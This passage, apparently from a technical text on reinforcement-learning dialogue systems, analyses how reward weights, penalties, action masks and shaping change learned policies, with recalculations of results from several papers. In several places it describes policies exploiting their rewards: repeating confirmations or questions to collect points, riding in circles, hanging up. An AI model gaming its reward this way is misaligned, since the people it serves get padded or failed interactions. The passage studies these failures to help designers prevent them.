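The confidence term in this experiment's reward is riskier than it looks. On every turn before the end, the system paid a fixed charge W_t and earned W_cl times the confidence level CL of the customer's last utterance. Leaving out the other terms, a turn therefore costs

W_t − W_cl × CL

If W_t = 1 and W_cl = 0.5, a yes/no answer at a confidence of 0.95 loses 0.53 points and a brand name at 0.6 loses 0.70, so the term reduces the penalty for easy questions. If W_cl were 1.2, the yes/no answer would gain 0.14 points, and the system could raise its score by repeatedly asking for the same confirmation. Pietquin and Renals leave the weights adjustable and give no values. Their policy did not repeat confirmations this way, but anyone copying the reward should keep W_cl below W_t.

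In *Investigation of Language Understanding Impact for Reinforcement Learning Based Dialogue Systems*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2017) studied errors in a system that books cinema tickets. They trained a DQN policy with a simulated user and introduced errors into two parts of the user's messages: the intent, such as informing or requesting, and the slot values. With error rates of 0, 10 and 20 per cent in both parts, the learned policy succeeded in 91, 79 and 76 per cent of dialogues, and a rule-based agent succeeded in 41, 21 and 12 per cent.

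Li and colleagues conclude that such agents can learn to double-check with users, which makes conversations slightly longer. The success rates are compatible with that but don't establish it. Suppose each booking depends on four values, and the 91 per cent success rate without errors is the ceiling. If every slot error ruined a booking and the agent never confirmed, success would fall to about 60 per cent at an error rate of 10 per cent and 37 per cent at 20 per cent, far below the reported results. But the simulator mixed three kinds of slot error, including missing values, which the agent can notice and ask about. If only the errors that put a wrong value in the right slot ruined bookings, and they made up a third of the total, an agent that never confirmed would reach about 79 and 69 per cent, and the reported result at 10 per cent would be no better than that.

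Longer dialogues don't show that the policy confirmed more either, since the extra turns could come from repeated questions or from failed calls that run long. Li and colleagues don't report the number of confirmations, which would be direct evidence. The rule-based agent was weak even without errors, so the learned policy's better performance is little evidence of when it confirmed.

Li and colleagues found that, among the three kinds of slot error, a wrong value in the right slot did the most damage, while raising the rate of intent errors made little difference. They suggest that an agent can tell when an intent looks wrong and ask for confirmation, whereas a wrong film title goes straight into the booking. They left this explanation for further experiments. If it is right, the learned policy asked for confirmation when a message looked odd but missed errors that looked normal, such as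 "Austin" for "Boston".

Designers seldom know exactly what error rate the telephone line will have, so they have to choose one for training. Li and colleagues cite a finding by Lemon and colleagues that policies trained with a lot of noise transferred to other conditions better than policies trained with little. A calculation for the three-slot flight booking also supports training with more noise. It assumes that a policy that never confirms takes five turns, that one that confirms every value separately adds 1 + e turns per slot, that S is 20 and that repairs always work.

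| Errors per value | Never confirms | Confirms every value |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14.4 | 12.0 |
| 15% | 7.3 | 11.6 |

A policy trained for a good line loses 4.3 points per call on a bad one, while a policy trained for a bad line loses 2.4 on a good one. A smaller success bonus would shift the balance towards training with fewer errors.

### Checking the call records

The quickest figure to collect is the share of explicit confirmations that callers answer with "no". If callers reject only 1 per cent of the values the system reads back one at a time, those questions catch too few errors to justify their turn penalties at S = 20.

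A policy can ask too many unnecessary questions even when users reject a high share of its confirmations. In the example with 80 per cent high-confidence cities, users answer "no" 15 per cent of the time if the policy confirms every city. That is well above the 5.3 per cent threshold, yet most of the questions are unnecessary. The designer should therefore group the values by confidence level and work out how often the values in each group were wrong and how often the system confirmed them. The system should confirm few values in groups with error rates below the threshold and many in groups above it. An implicit confirmation should count as only partial protection.

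In simulation, the true value is available, so checking the system's value against it takes no extra work. With recordings of human callers, someone has to listen to a sample that includes calls where the system confirmed nothing. Callers who never heard a confirmation had no chance to say "no", so the count of rejections leaves out errors that the policy missed by skipping confirmation.

Groups with error rates close to the threshold take a lot of data to classify, but misclassifying them matters little. Distinguishing an error rate of 4 per cent from the threshold of 5.3 per cent takes roughly 900 answers. Confirming a value that is wrong 4 per cent of the time lowers the expected reward by only about a quarter of a point, so the designer can concentrate on groups further from the threshold.

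If a group has the wrong amount of confirmation, the designer can override the policy to find out whether the reward or the training caused it. She runs the same simulated calls with the learned policy and with a rule that skips confirmation for high-confidence values, then compares the average rewards. If the rule scores higher, the learned policy was not optimal, probably because it had too little training or its state leaves out the confidence level. If the rule scores lower, the confirmations are worth the extra turns under the stated reward. If they still annoy callers, either the reward weights or the simulator's error rate is wrong.

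To detect skipped confirmations, she reverses the test and makes the system confirm low-confidence values. A lower score is harder to interpret in this test, because a simulator whose callers never correct errors would also produce one. Before blaming the turn penalty, she should compare how often simulated and recorded callers correct a wrong value, separately for explicit and implicit confirmations.

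## Measuring how much the policy depends on the weights

A designer who can't decide between a success bonus of 20 and one of 40 can train the system with each and compare the two policies. If they behave alike, the choice doesn't matter much. Repeating this over a range of values is called a sweep. It measures, for one system, the sensitivity that Paek warned about in general.

### Running a sweep

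With no failure penalty, only the ratio S/c affects the optimal policy, so the designer can fix the turn penalty c at 1 and vary the success bonus S. Values that grow by a constant factor, such as 5, 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160, cover the range better than equal steps, because going from 5 to 10 doubles the ratio, as does going from 80 to 160. Adding S = 0 includes the earlier check for software faults, since a working learner should then hang up at once. The designer keeps the success test, the state, the simulator, the discount factor and the turn limit the same.

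At each value of S, the designer trains several policies that differ only in their random seed, the number that determines the program's random choices. She then switches off learning, runs every policy against the same simulated callers, and plots how the success rate, the average dialogue length, and the frequency of each kind of action change with S.

A calculation for the three-slot flight booking illustrates how the best policy can depend on S. Suppose the recogniser gets each value right four times in five. The system can hang up, accept every value and finish in five turns, or confirm some or all of the values until the caller says yes. Without discounting or a turn limit, hanging up is best when S is below 7.8. Between 7.8 and 9.2, the best policy accepts every value and books the right flight in 51 per cent of calls. Above 9.2, it confirms every value and always succeeds. Raising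 S from 7 to 10 therefore takes the success rate from 0 to 100 per cent, and the best policy stays the same if S is then raised to 200.

Learned policies produce smoother curves, but the shape is similar, with a steep part followed by a plateau.

### One policy for many weights

A sweep with nine values of S, five seeds and 4,000 training dialogues per policy takes 180,000 simulated dialogues for a single task. In *Reward-Balancing for Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems using Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues reduced this number by training one policy that takes the weights as an input. Before each training dialogue, their program draws random weights for success and length and uses them to score that dialogue. It learns Q(b, a, w), an estimate of the value of action a in belief state b under weights w. After training, the researchers can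 set w to any value and observe the policy's behaviour without retraining it.

Their reward for a dialogue of T turns is

R = 40w_s − 2w_l T if the task was completed
R = −2w_l T if it was not

where the success weight w_s and the length weight w_l add up to 1. Equal weights give the familiar bonus of 20 and penalty of 1. In general the ratio S/c is 20w_s/(1 − w_s), so the nine success weights they tested, from 0.1 to 0.9, correspond to bonuses from 2.2 to 180 at a turn penalty of 1.

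The multi-objective policy needed 3,000 training dialogues per task, while nine separate policies needed 9,000, or 1,000 each. Both figures are for one seed, and the researchers used five. The difference would be larger if each separate policy trained for 4,000 dialogues, the length of the final training runs, because the nine would then need 36,000. Testing takes 13,500 dialogues per task with either approach, at 300 for each combination of weight and seed.

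The shared policy is also less accurate. It uses a version of GP-SARSA, which estimates an action's value from similar situations it has already met, and a function called a kernel defines what counts as similar. Ultes and colleagues added a linear kernel for the weights to the linear kernel for the belief state. Mathematically, this limits the estimate to the form

Q(b, a, w) = f_a(b) + g_a(w)

If the two kernels are added, a change of weights raises or lowers the value of an action by the same amount in every belief state. But a larger success bonus should make asking "Did you say Boston?" much more attractive when Boston is doubtful and hardly more attractive when it is nearly certain. Multiplying the kernels would let the effect of the weights vary with the belief state.

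### Results on six tasks

Ultes and colleagues tried the method on six tasks in the PyDial simulator, with an error rate of 15 per cent. On every task, the success rate rose with the success weight up to some point and then levelled off. They chose a weight by hand just past the start of each plateau, in case the multi-objective curves were slightly wrong. Further along the plateau, a larger bonus produces no more successes and only makes long calls matter less, so that the learner becomes, in their words, "insensitive to potentially irritating actions such as repeat". With too small a bonus, the system may offer unsuitable results before it has learned what the user wants.

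They then trained new single-objective policies for 4,000 dialogues, some with the standard bonus of 20 and some with the chosen one. In each pair of numbers in the table, the first is for the standard bonus and the second is for the chosen one. The last column is calculated from the others, using S = 20 and c = 1 for both policies.

| Task | Chosen S | Success rate (%) | Turns | Score at S = 20 |
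|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge restaurants | 14 | 88.8, 86.2 | 6.4, 6.3 | 11.4, 10.9 |
| Cambridge hotels | 30 | 75.1, 79.8 | 8.1, 8.2 | 6.9, 7.8 |
| San Francisco restaurants | 47 | 62.4, 65.7 | 8.5, 9.1 | 4.0, 4.0 |
| San Francisco hotels | 30 | 66.7, 69.4 | 8.0, 8.0 | 5.3, 5.9 |
| Televisions | 30 | 75.7, 80.5 | 7.4, 7.4 | 7.7, 8.7 |
| Laptops | 47 | 44.6, 54.6 | 7.5, 8.7 | 1.4, 2.2 |

The laptop task improved most, with ten more successes per hundred dialogues, though its dialogues were 1.2 turns longer on average. Both hotel tasks and the television task also succeeded more often, with almost no change in dialogue length.

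The method failed on Cambridge restaurants. The researchers lowered the bonus to 14 based on the multi-objective curve, and the success rate fell by 2.6 points. They later trained separate policies at each weight, and the resulting curve looked different and did not support their choice. They suspect the kernel caused the error, which fits the limitation described above, and note that setting a minimum success weight would have prevented it. A designer could also train a few separate policies at values near the chosen one before adopting it.

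The paper's text assigns a success weight of 0.6 to San Francisco restaurants and 0.7 to San Francisco hotels, equivalent to bonuses of 30 and 47, but its results table swaps the two. The paper does not resolve the conflict, so the two San Francisco rows are not reliable evidence that restaurants need a larger bonus than hotels.

Ultes and colleagues report that all six differences in success rate are statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, but they do not describe the data they tested. If they compared 1,500 dialogues per condition (five seeds with 300 each), the 2.7-point gain on San Francisco hotels has a standard error of 1.7 points and would normally not be significant at that level. On the same assumption, the gains on laptops, televisions and Cambridge hotels are all more than twice their standard errors.

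### A baseline that was not optimal for its own reward

On the laptop task, the policy trained with the standard bonus scores

0.446 × 20 − 7.5 = 1.4

Hanging up on the first turn scores −1, so the system averaged only 2.4 points more than it would have by hanging up immediately. If every dialogue of that length had succeeded, the average would have been 12.5.

The policy trained with a bonus of 47 scores 2.2 under the same standard reward, higher than the baseline policy trained to maximise it. The baseline was therefore not optimal for its own reward. On every task in the table except San Francisco restaurants, where the scores are practically tied, the policy trained with the larger bonus scores higher at S = 20. On Cambridge restaurants the larger bonus is the standard one, and that policy also scores higher under the reward with S = 14, by 6.0 to 5.8.

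A designer can check any pair of policies from a sweep in this way. Suppose the optimal policy for a bonus S₁ succeeds with probability p₁ in T₁ turns, and the optimal policy for a larger bonus S₂ succeeds with probability p₂ in T₂ turns. Each must score at least as well as the other under its own reward:

p₁S₁ − cT₁ ≥ p₂S₁ − cT₂
p₂S₂ − cT₂ ≥ p₁S₂ − cT₁

Adding the two lines gives p₂ ≥ p₁, so a larger bonus can never lower the success rate of an optimal policy. If the success rate does rise, then

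S₁ ≤ c(T₂ − T₁)/(p₂ − p₁) ≤ S₂

The middle term is the turn penalty incurred per additional success. On the laptop task it is 1.2/0.10, or 12. With a bonus of 20, an optimal policy would already have taken those extra turns, because each additional success would add 20 points for 12 points of penalties. On the television task, the extra successes required no additional turns. Mild discounting changes the limits slightly but can't account for gaps like these.

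The sweep mainly found weights that made learning work better within 4,000 dialogues. Changing the trade-off between success and length can't explain most of the improvement, because the better policies were also better under the old trade-off. A larger bonus may have helped by making early successes stand out more clearly from the penalties for long failed calls. Longer training with a bonus of 20 might have closed the gap.

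The size of the bonus and penalty could also matter, apart from their ratio. Two further training runs would separate these explanations. One, with S = 47 and c = 2.35, increases both numbers but keeps the ratio at 20. The other, with S = 20 and c = 0.43, keeps the original bonus but raises the ratio to about 47. If only the first run improves on the baseline, the improvement comes from the scale of the reward, and the designer can get it without giving the caller's time less weight relative to success.

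The laptop figures also show why average rewards from different points of a sweep can't be compared. When each policy is scored by the reward it was trained on, the new policy earns 17.0 points and the baseline 1.4, a difference of 15.5 before rounding. But with a bonus of 47, the baseline would earn 13.5 for the same actions. Twelve points of the difference therefore come from the larger bonus and only 3.5 from better behaviour. A designer should score all the policies with one fixed reward, or plot success and length separately so that readers can apply their own ratio.

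### Mixing success with estimated satisfaction

A sweep can also vary the balance between two different goals. Ultes and Maier (2021), in *Blending Task Success and User Satisfaction*, trained policies for Cambridge restaurants on a mixture of task success and "interaction quality", a rating from 1 (extremely unsatisfied) to 5 (satisfied). Their reward was

R = w × 20 × success + (1 − w) × 5(q − 1) − T

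where success is 1 or 0, q is the estimated quality at the end of the dialogue, and w is the weight on success. Both parts range from 0 to 20. In a second version, the gated reward, a dialogue earns points for quality only if it also succeeds.

A program, rather than a person, rated the quality of these dialogues, using the recogniser's output and the system's actions. It had learned to do so from three experts' turn-by-turn ratings of 200 recorded calls to a bus information line in Pittsburgh.

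Ultes and Maier used the multi-objective method with five seeds, an error rate of 15 per cent and simulated users who volunteered little information. The table gives averages over the five policies.

| Weight on success | Success, plain (%) | Quality, plain | Success, gated (%) | Quality, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78 | 2.58 | 80 | 2.75 |
| 0.3 | 83 | 2.50 | 85 | 2.79 |
| 0.6 | 88 | 2.34 | 88 | 2.54 |
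| 1 | 90 | 1.96 | 87 | 2.31 |

As the weight on success increased, the policy succeeded more often, but its estimated quality fell. The researchers chose a weight of 0.6 as a compromise. Average length stayed between 7.4 and 7.9 turns at every weight, so measuring only length would have hidden the effect of the weights.

To compare the policies, the researchers built 252 test states, varying the system's certainty about one slot from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 while the other two slots were either unknown or certain. They recorded the action each policy chose at each weight. Under the gated reward, moving all the weight from quality to success changed the action in 31 per cent of the states. Many confirmations became requests, but the system's restaurant offers mostly stayed the same.

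Ultes and Maier found that confirming raised user satisfaction as estimated by a program trained on bus calls. This result is narrower than their conclusion that proper grounding increases user satisfaction. They planned a comparison with people but had not yet run it.

The 31 per cent figure also counts all test states equally, although a real dialogue may rarely reach some of them. Some of the policies made no offer in any of the 252 states, so the set misses part of the behaviour. The researchers' finding that behaviour drifted steadily away from each extreme is less informative than it looks. If they kept the additive kernel from 2017, each action's estimated value changes linearly with w. An action that stops having the highest value can then never regain it, so the drift could not have reversed.

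When w = 1, quality no longer counts, so the plain and gated rewards are identical. The policies trained on them still differ by 3 points in success and 0.35 in quality, and these differences can only come from training. The quality difference is nearly as large as the whole effect of the weights on quality under the gated reward, which is 0.44, so differences of this size in a sweep may not be due to the weights.

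The results also varied between seeds. With the gated reward and all the weight on success, the five policies succeeded in 82 to 90 per cent of dialogues. One seed produced 94 per cent success with equal weights but only 82 per cent with all the weight on success, so a designer who had used only that seed would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the success weight. The standard deviation across seeds is roughly 4 to 6 points. A designer would need about 18 seeds in each of two independently trained groups to detect a 3-point difference between them.

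Comparing weights within the same policy is more reliable. In all five policies, moving the weight from quality to success raised the success rate and lowered the estimated quality.

Researchers still combine rewards in this way. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) adds a reward for eliciting positive emotion at each turn to a reward for task success over the whole dialogue, and one parameter sets their relative weights.

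### Counting the actions that change

In Pietquin's computer-shop task, two policies were learned with rewards that differed only in how they measured dialogue length. One reward counted user turns, and the other also counted database searches. The figures are averages per dialogue.

| Action | User turns only | User turns and searches |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Question about one feature | 0.87 | 1.57 |
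| Request to relax a constraint | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Database search | 3.13 | 1.22 |

Penalizing searches reduced them by 1.9 per dialogue and added one user turn. Most of the increase in turns came from questions about a single feature, which nearly doubled, and the rest came from slightly more confirmations and requests to relax a constraint. The average match with the customer's wishes hardly changed, so again the success measure alone would not have revealed a substantial change in how the system talks.

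Counts like these should be compared with chance. Tetreault and Litman (2006) made such a comparison for the physics tutor in *Comparing the Utility of State Features in Spoken Dialogue Using Reinforcement Learning*. They kept the reward fixed and changed the information in the state, so their results don't measure sensitivity to the reward, but the same method could be used to measure it. They added one feature at a time to a state with six values, which gave 12 new states, and counted how many had a different best action from before. Recording whether the tutor was repeating a concept changed the best action in 10 of the 12 states, and recording the student's percentage of correct answers changed it in 4. A random feature changed it in 5.1 on average, so the 4 changes are no evidence that the percentage matters.

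In a reward sweep, the equivalent control is to train two policies with the same weights but different seeds and count the states where they disagree. Only disagreement beyond that level is evidence that the weights had an effect. Tetreault and Litman also counted each change in proportion to how often the situation occurred in their recordings. The restaurant experiment treated all test states equally, which the same method would correct.

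A policy that is still changing when training stops can make the weights look more influential than they are. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Build a Better Model of Dialogue State*, Tetreault and Litman checked whether their policy had settled by adding data from their 20 students one student at a time, in 20 random orders, and recalculating the policy after each addition. After 15 students, most of the remaining changes were in rare states. A designer running a sweep can save the policy at regular intervals and count how many actions differ from the final version.

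Neither paper compares rewards. A later tutoring experiment, *An evaluation of pedagogical tutorial tactics for a natural language tutoring system*, did vary the goal. It used existing interaction data to learn two sets of policies, one favouring tutoring decisions that contribute to learning and the other with a contrasting aim. Such a contrast is a useful extreme to include in a sweep of the weights, because if opposite goals produce the same behaviour, small changes to the weights are unlikely to matter.

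### Plain success against a composite reward

Designers sometimes add small rewards for good behavior to try to guide the system. In *Jointly Reinforced User Simulator and Task-oriented Dialog System with Simplified Generative Architecture*, Liu, Ou and colleagues (2022) tested whether this helps. They built both their system and their simulated user on the language model GPT-2. Both first learned from recorded conversations about several tasks, such as booking hotels, and then improved by reinforcement learning against each other.

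The plain reward gave every turn 1 if the dialogue succeeded and 0 if it failed. The composite reward added 0.1 for each request, subtracted 0.5 for each repetition, and added the proportion of tasks completed. A third version passed the composite reward through a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The researchers tested each system on 1,000 user goals.

| Reward | Success rate (%) |
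|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 83.0 |
| Plain success | 92.9 |
| Composite | 91.6 |
| Composite, squeezed to 0–1 | 86.4 |

The plain success reward scored 1.3 points higher than the composite reward, but this difference is about the size of its standard error. The result is better evidence that the extra terms were unnecessary than that they did harm.

The drop to 86.4 per cent is too large to dismiss as sampling error. Liu and colleagues introduced the sigmoid to remove the influence of the reward's range, but it also moves the zero point. Leaving aside requests and repetitions, the reward for a turn rises from 0 to 0.5 in a dialogue that completed nothing and falls from 1 to 0.73 in one that completed everything. Their published update rule makes each action more likely in proportion to its reward, without first subtracting an average. The program therefore reinforced complete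 failures about two-thirds as strongly as complete successes. This explanation is based on a calculation from the formulas, and Liu and colleagues do not test it in the paper.

Anyone reusing the plain reward would also need the original update rule, which credits each turn only with that turn's own reward, so a long successful dialogue is no better than a short one. Under Q-learning, a successful dialogue would earn one point per turn, so the best policy would prolong it.

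These success rates depend heavily on the simulated user. The trained system reached 92.9 per cent with a simulated user that had also been trained by reinforcement learning. With the original simulated user, it succeeded in only 84.1 per cent of dialogues, barely more than the 83.0 per cent before training. On recorded conversations from the test data, the success rate rose from 71.5 to 74.0 per cent, so the system did improve beyond learning to cooperate with its trained partner, though by far less than ten points.

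### Where the policy is sensitive

Paek and Pietquin describe learned policies as highly sensitive, and Pietquin concludes that "little changes in the parameters could lead to silly strategies". But his example introduced a new success measure and a new state variable rather than a small change to a weight. For weights alone, the flight-booking calculation supports the claim between bonuses of 7 and 10 and contradicts it above 10. If the action counts are also flat across a plateau, a designer can treat the exact bonus within it as unimportant.

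Discounting can cause part of a plateau, because it adds an implicit turn penalty that grows with the bonus. At a discount factor of 0.99 and c = 1, a bonus of 80 equals about 44 effective turn penalties and a bonus of 180 equals about 64, so more than doubling the bonus raises the incentive to take extra turns by less than half. If the success curve flattens at large bonuses, repeating a few points without discounting will show whether the task or the discount factor is responsible.

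The position of the plateau also depends on the recogniser. If it gets 95 per cent of the flight caller's values right instead of 80 per cent, the bonus above which the best policy confirms everything rises from 9.2 to 23.2. If a designer with a bonus of 20 buys the better recogniser and retrains, the new optimal policy stops confirming and the success rate falls from 100 to 86 per cent. The average reward still rises because the calls are much shorter. A sweep at a single error rate would not reveal this drop in success.

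Simulation makes sensitivity easier to measure because the designer can hold everything but the weights constant, so a difference that persists over enough seeds must come from the weights. But the result applies to that simulator, and Casanueva and colleagues warned that tests in one or a few environments may not carry over to others. The two Cambridge restaurant experiments both used PyDial, GP-SARSA, a bonus of 20 and an error rate of 15 per cent, yet the benchmark policy succeeded in 95.1 per cent of dialogues and the baseline of Ultes and colleagues in 88.8 per cent. Other differences in the set-up affected success more than changing the bonus from 20 to 14 did.

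A sweep also can't determine which weight is right. Choosing the start of the plateau means accepting almost any number of extra turns for another success. With a recogniser that gets 99 per cent of values right, the flight system reaches its plateau only at a bonus of 103, where it takes three more turns on every call to raise the success rate from 97 to 100 per cent. An airline that loses 25 dollars on each wrong ticket may accept the longer calls, but a restaurant guide probably would not.

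## Repairing a reward that the policy exploits

Changing the weights is the easiest repair, but no weights on length and success would have stopped Pietquin's first computer-shop system from offering 97 notebooks. In such cases the designer can penalise the act, forbid it, guide the training towards better behaviour, or keep the policy close to behaviour that already works. Which of these helps depends on whether the fault lies in the reward, the training or the simulator.

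### Penalising the act

The obvious first step is to subtract points whenever the system does the unwanted thing. Shi and Yu (2018), in *Sentiment Adaptive End-to-End Dialog Systems*, tried this on a simulated bus information system that needed a departure point, a destination and a time. Their standard reward paid 20 for success and subtracted 10 for failure and 1 for every other turn. In a second version, a program estimated the caller's mood, and a turn could score

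−5P(negative) − P(neutral) + 10P(positive)

Simulated callers have no moods, so Shi and Yu took moods from recorded calls to a bus line. For each simulated turn, they looked for a recorded one where the system had asked each question the same number of times. They found a match for only 36 per cent of turns and drew a recorded turn at random for the rest. A third version replaced the random draws with a penalty of 2.5 for a repeated question and 1 for any other turn. The fourth also subtracted a point whenever the caller interrupted.

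| Reward | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 92.4 |
| Estimated mood, with random draws | 93.8 |
| Estimated mood, with a repetition penalty | 94.1 |
| The same, with an interruption penalty | 94.3 |

All three new rewards also shortened the calls. But 1.4 of the 1.9 points gained came before there was any penalty for repetition, and the last step, from 94.1 to 94.3, was not statistically significant. Shi and Yu report success and length but not how often the system repeated itself, so their results don't show that the penalty reduced repetition.

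The mood estimates may also have worked simply as a higher turn penalty. If the program rates a turn as equally likely to be negative or neutral, the turn loses 3 points instead of 1. A control with a plain turn penalty of 2 or 3 would show whether the caller's mood mattered, but none of the four rewards is such a control.

The size of the repetition penalty mattered more than whether there was one. Raising it from 2.5 to 5 left the success rate about the same, but raising it to 10 greatly reduced the rate. Shi and Yu think the large penalty made the learner give less weight to the mood estimates.

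A 10-point penalty would not make a necessary repetition a bad choice in the simulator, which garbled only one answer in ten. If the system lacks one value, asking again is worth about 7 points on average even after the penalty, at a discount factor of 0.9, while failing scores −10. The drop therefore probably came from training, when a system that still acts mostly at random repeats itself constantly and loses 10 points each time.

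On a worse line, the same penalty for repeated questions can change the best policy. In the three-slot flight booking with a recogniser that gets half the values right, the patient policy, which asks again after every "no", scored 6 on average. If each repeated question loses 2.5 points instead of 1, it scores 1.5. At 10 points, every policy that continues the call scores below −1, so a penalty meant to reduce repetition makes hanging up the best policy.

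A repetition penalty also discourages confirmation, because the system must ask its question again when the user answers "no". With a penalty of 10 points per repetition, confirming a value is worthwhile only if the recogniser is wrong more than 10 per cent of the time, compared with 5.3 per cent under the standard reward.

Interruption penalties have a similar side effect. When the system asks "And where do you want to fly to from Austin?", a caller who cuts in with "No, Boston" is giving the correction the system needs. The policy can avoid the penalty if it stops repeating values back. Shi and Yu also observed that callers, especially repeat callers, tend to interrupt long prompts, so an interruption may come from someone who knows the system well.

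Terms that add points need even more care. Under the mood formula, a turn earns a positive score if the program assigns more than a one-in-eleven probability to the caller being in a good mood and the rest to her being neutral. A long chat with a cheerful caller would score more than a quick booking. Shi and Yu were unlikely to run into this problem, since only 10 of the 517 turns they labelled by hand were positive.

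Penalising an act is safer when the act is never useful. In *An Asynchronous Updating Reinforcement Learning Framework for Task-Oriented Dialog System*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained a system to collect phone numbers a few digits at a time. They gave 2 points for success and subtracted 1 for failure, 0.05 for each turn, and another 0.05 for mistakes such as confirming an empty slot. Confirming an empty slot already wastes a turn, so the optimal policy would avoid it without the extra penalty. The penalty can only help the system learn to avoid it sooner. Zhang and colleagues didn't train a system without the penalty, so we don't know whether it did.

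A penalty can correct a reward whose best policy is bad, or discourage behaviour that works only on simulated callers. It adds another weight to set and requires repeating the calculations described earlier, including the check on whether hanging up now scores best. It is a poor fix for a system that hangs up because it is undertrained, since penalties for other acts lower the score of clumsy early conversations and make hanging up look even better.

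### Forbidding the act

An action mask blocks an act completely. If the act is only penalised, the policy will still choose it when the gain elsewhere outweighs the penalty, and a system that is still exploring will sometimes choose it at random.

Williams (2008), in *Integrating expert knowledge into POMDP optimization for spoken dialog systems*, argues that designers often want "constraints rather than merely preferences". A ticket machine, for example, should never print a ticket before asking for the departure city. Changing the reward to discourage this doesn't guarantee that it won't happen, complicates the design of the state, and is an unfamiliar way for designers to express what they want.

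Williams worked on a voice dialler that connected callers to any of 50,000 AT&T employees. At each turn, a hand-written controller listed one or more allowed actions, and the learned policy picked the one with the highest estimated value. On the first turn, the system could only ask for the employee's name. It could transfer the call only after trying to confirm the name, and could ask for the city only if several employees shared that name.

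He trained policies with and without these restrictions on between 10 and 10,000 simulated dialogues, with ten runs at each size. The reward was 20 for a correct transfer, −20 for a wrong one and −1 per action. With enough training, both kinds of policy reached roughly the same success rate, which was higher than that of the original hand-written dialler. The restricted policies needed far fewer dialogues to reach that rate and varied less between runs.

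Requiring confirmation before every transfer could lower the score slightly. With those rewards, confirming a name is worthwhile only if it has more than about a 2.6 per cent chance of being wrong. Below that threshold, the unrestricted optimum is to transfer the caller at once, while the restricted policy must first spend a turn on confirmation. Most companies would gladly give up one point per call to guarantee that confirmation.

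Williams also warns that the learner can estimate the value of its current options incorrectly, because it receives only a summary of the conversation, which may not show which actions the rules will allow later. A designer can reduce this risk by including in the state whatever information the rules use, such as whether the system has already tried to confirm the name.

Heeman (2007), in *Combining Reinforcement Learning with Information-State Update Rules*, objects that reinforcement learning has no formal way of specifying hand-written restrictions. He combines it with update rules, which state an action's preconditions and effects. In the flight system, a rule might allow presenting a flight only when both cities and a date are known, and then record that the caller has heard an offer.

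### The benchmark with and without masks

Casanueva and colleagues used masks that depend on the system's belief state. For instance, the toolkit blocks confirmation of the food type when the system is certain that the user has not given one. The table shows success rates after 4,000 training dialogues with 15 per cent recognition errors, with the masked result first in each pair and the unmasked result second. eNAC, like A2C, adjusts the policy directly instead of deriving it from estimated values alone.

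| Algorithm | Cambridge restaurants | San Francisco restaurants | Laptops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GP-SARSA | 95.1, 91.5 | 81.6, 81.6 | 68.3, 72.7 |
| DQN | 93.4, 90.0 | 60.9, 77.8 | 61.1, 68.7 |
| A2C | 74.6, 64.7 | 39.1, 38.8 | 37.0, 27.3 |
| eNAC | 90.8, 85.3 | 84.6, 61.7 | 76.6, 52.8 |

On the smallest task, masks helped every algorithm. On the two larger ones, eNAC did 23 to 24 points better with masks, but DQN did 17 and 8 points worse. DQN was also worse with masks on both larger tasks when there were no recognition errors.

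Good policies were available under the masks on these two tasks, since eNAC with masks achieved both a higher success rate and a higher average reward than DQN without them. DQN with masks failed to find those policies. Casanueva and colleagues describe DQN as highly unstable on larger tasks, which may be part of the reason. After 10,000 dialogues, the disadvantage of DQN with masks had almost vanished on the laptop task with recognition errors, but it had grown from 4 points to 11 on the laptop task without errors. Masks won't necessarily speed up every learner, so a designer should train with and without them before deciding whether to use them.

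### What a rule lets through and what it shuts out

A mask blocks an act regardless of why the policy chose it, but doesn't change the reward. Suppose the flight line is so bad that the system can't understand callers and no booking ever succeeds, and the designer stops the system from saying goodbye until it has presented a flight. Instead of hanging up immediately, the best policy now presents an arbitrary flight on the first turn and says goodbye on the second, for a score of −2. If the designer also requires three filled slots before an offer, the system has to keep questioning a caller it can't understand. The designer then needs to allow another way to end the call, such as a transfer to a person, and check that the system doesn't transfer everyone.

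Rules can also exclude good strategies that the designer did not foresee. Pietquin's improved policy made its offer after learning four preferences. A sensible-sounding rule that required all seven would have forced it to ask three more questions. Casanueva and colleagues warn that badly designed masks can lead to suboptimal policies.

This objection is strongest against rules about efficiency, where the designer is guessing at something the system could learn. It is weak against a rule that the system must verify a password before giving access to an account. The designer can test doubtful rules by lifting one at a time in simulation, retraining, and comparing the average rewards. If the average reward rises, she should read some of the new dialogues before dropping the rule, because the policy may have found either a better strategy or a new exploit.

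### Guidance that leaves the best policy unchanged

Another way to steer the system is to reward it for progress. Suppose the flight system earns 2 points each time the caller gives a value. With a turn penalty of 1, every answer earns a net point, even if the system already had the value. The highest-scoring policy therefore repeats old questions until just before the turn limit, then books the flight. Similarly, a program that earned points for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal learned to ride in circles.

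Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known "bugs" of this sort to the form of the extra reward. The safe form starts from a potential Φ(s), a number that the designer assigns to each state to say how promising it is. When the system moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. (F(s, s′) is the usual notation for this extra reward and has nothing to do with the failure penalty F.) The system gains points by reaching a more promising state and loses them by falling back. Researchers call this potential-based shaping.

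In an example call of three turns, the system asks an open question and gets both cities, asks for the date, then presents a flight and ends the call. The potential is 2 points per filled slot and zero once the call is over, with γ = 0.99.

| Turn | Potential before | Potential after | Extra reward | Discounted to the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | 0 | 4 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Question about the date | 4 | 6 | 1.94 | 1.92 |
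| Flight and goodbye | 6 | 0 | −6.00 | −5.88 |

The last column adds up to zero. Written out for the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, the total is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential in the middle of the call is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. With Φ(s₃) = 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains. Every call that starts in the same state gets this total, whatever the system does, so the ranking of policies can't change.

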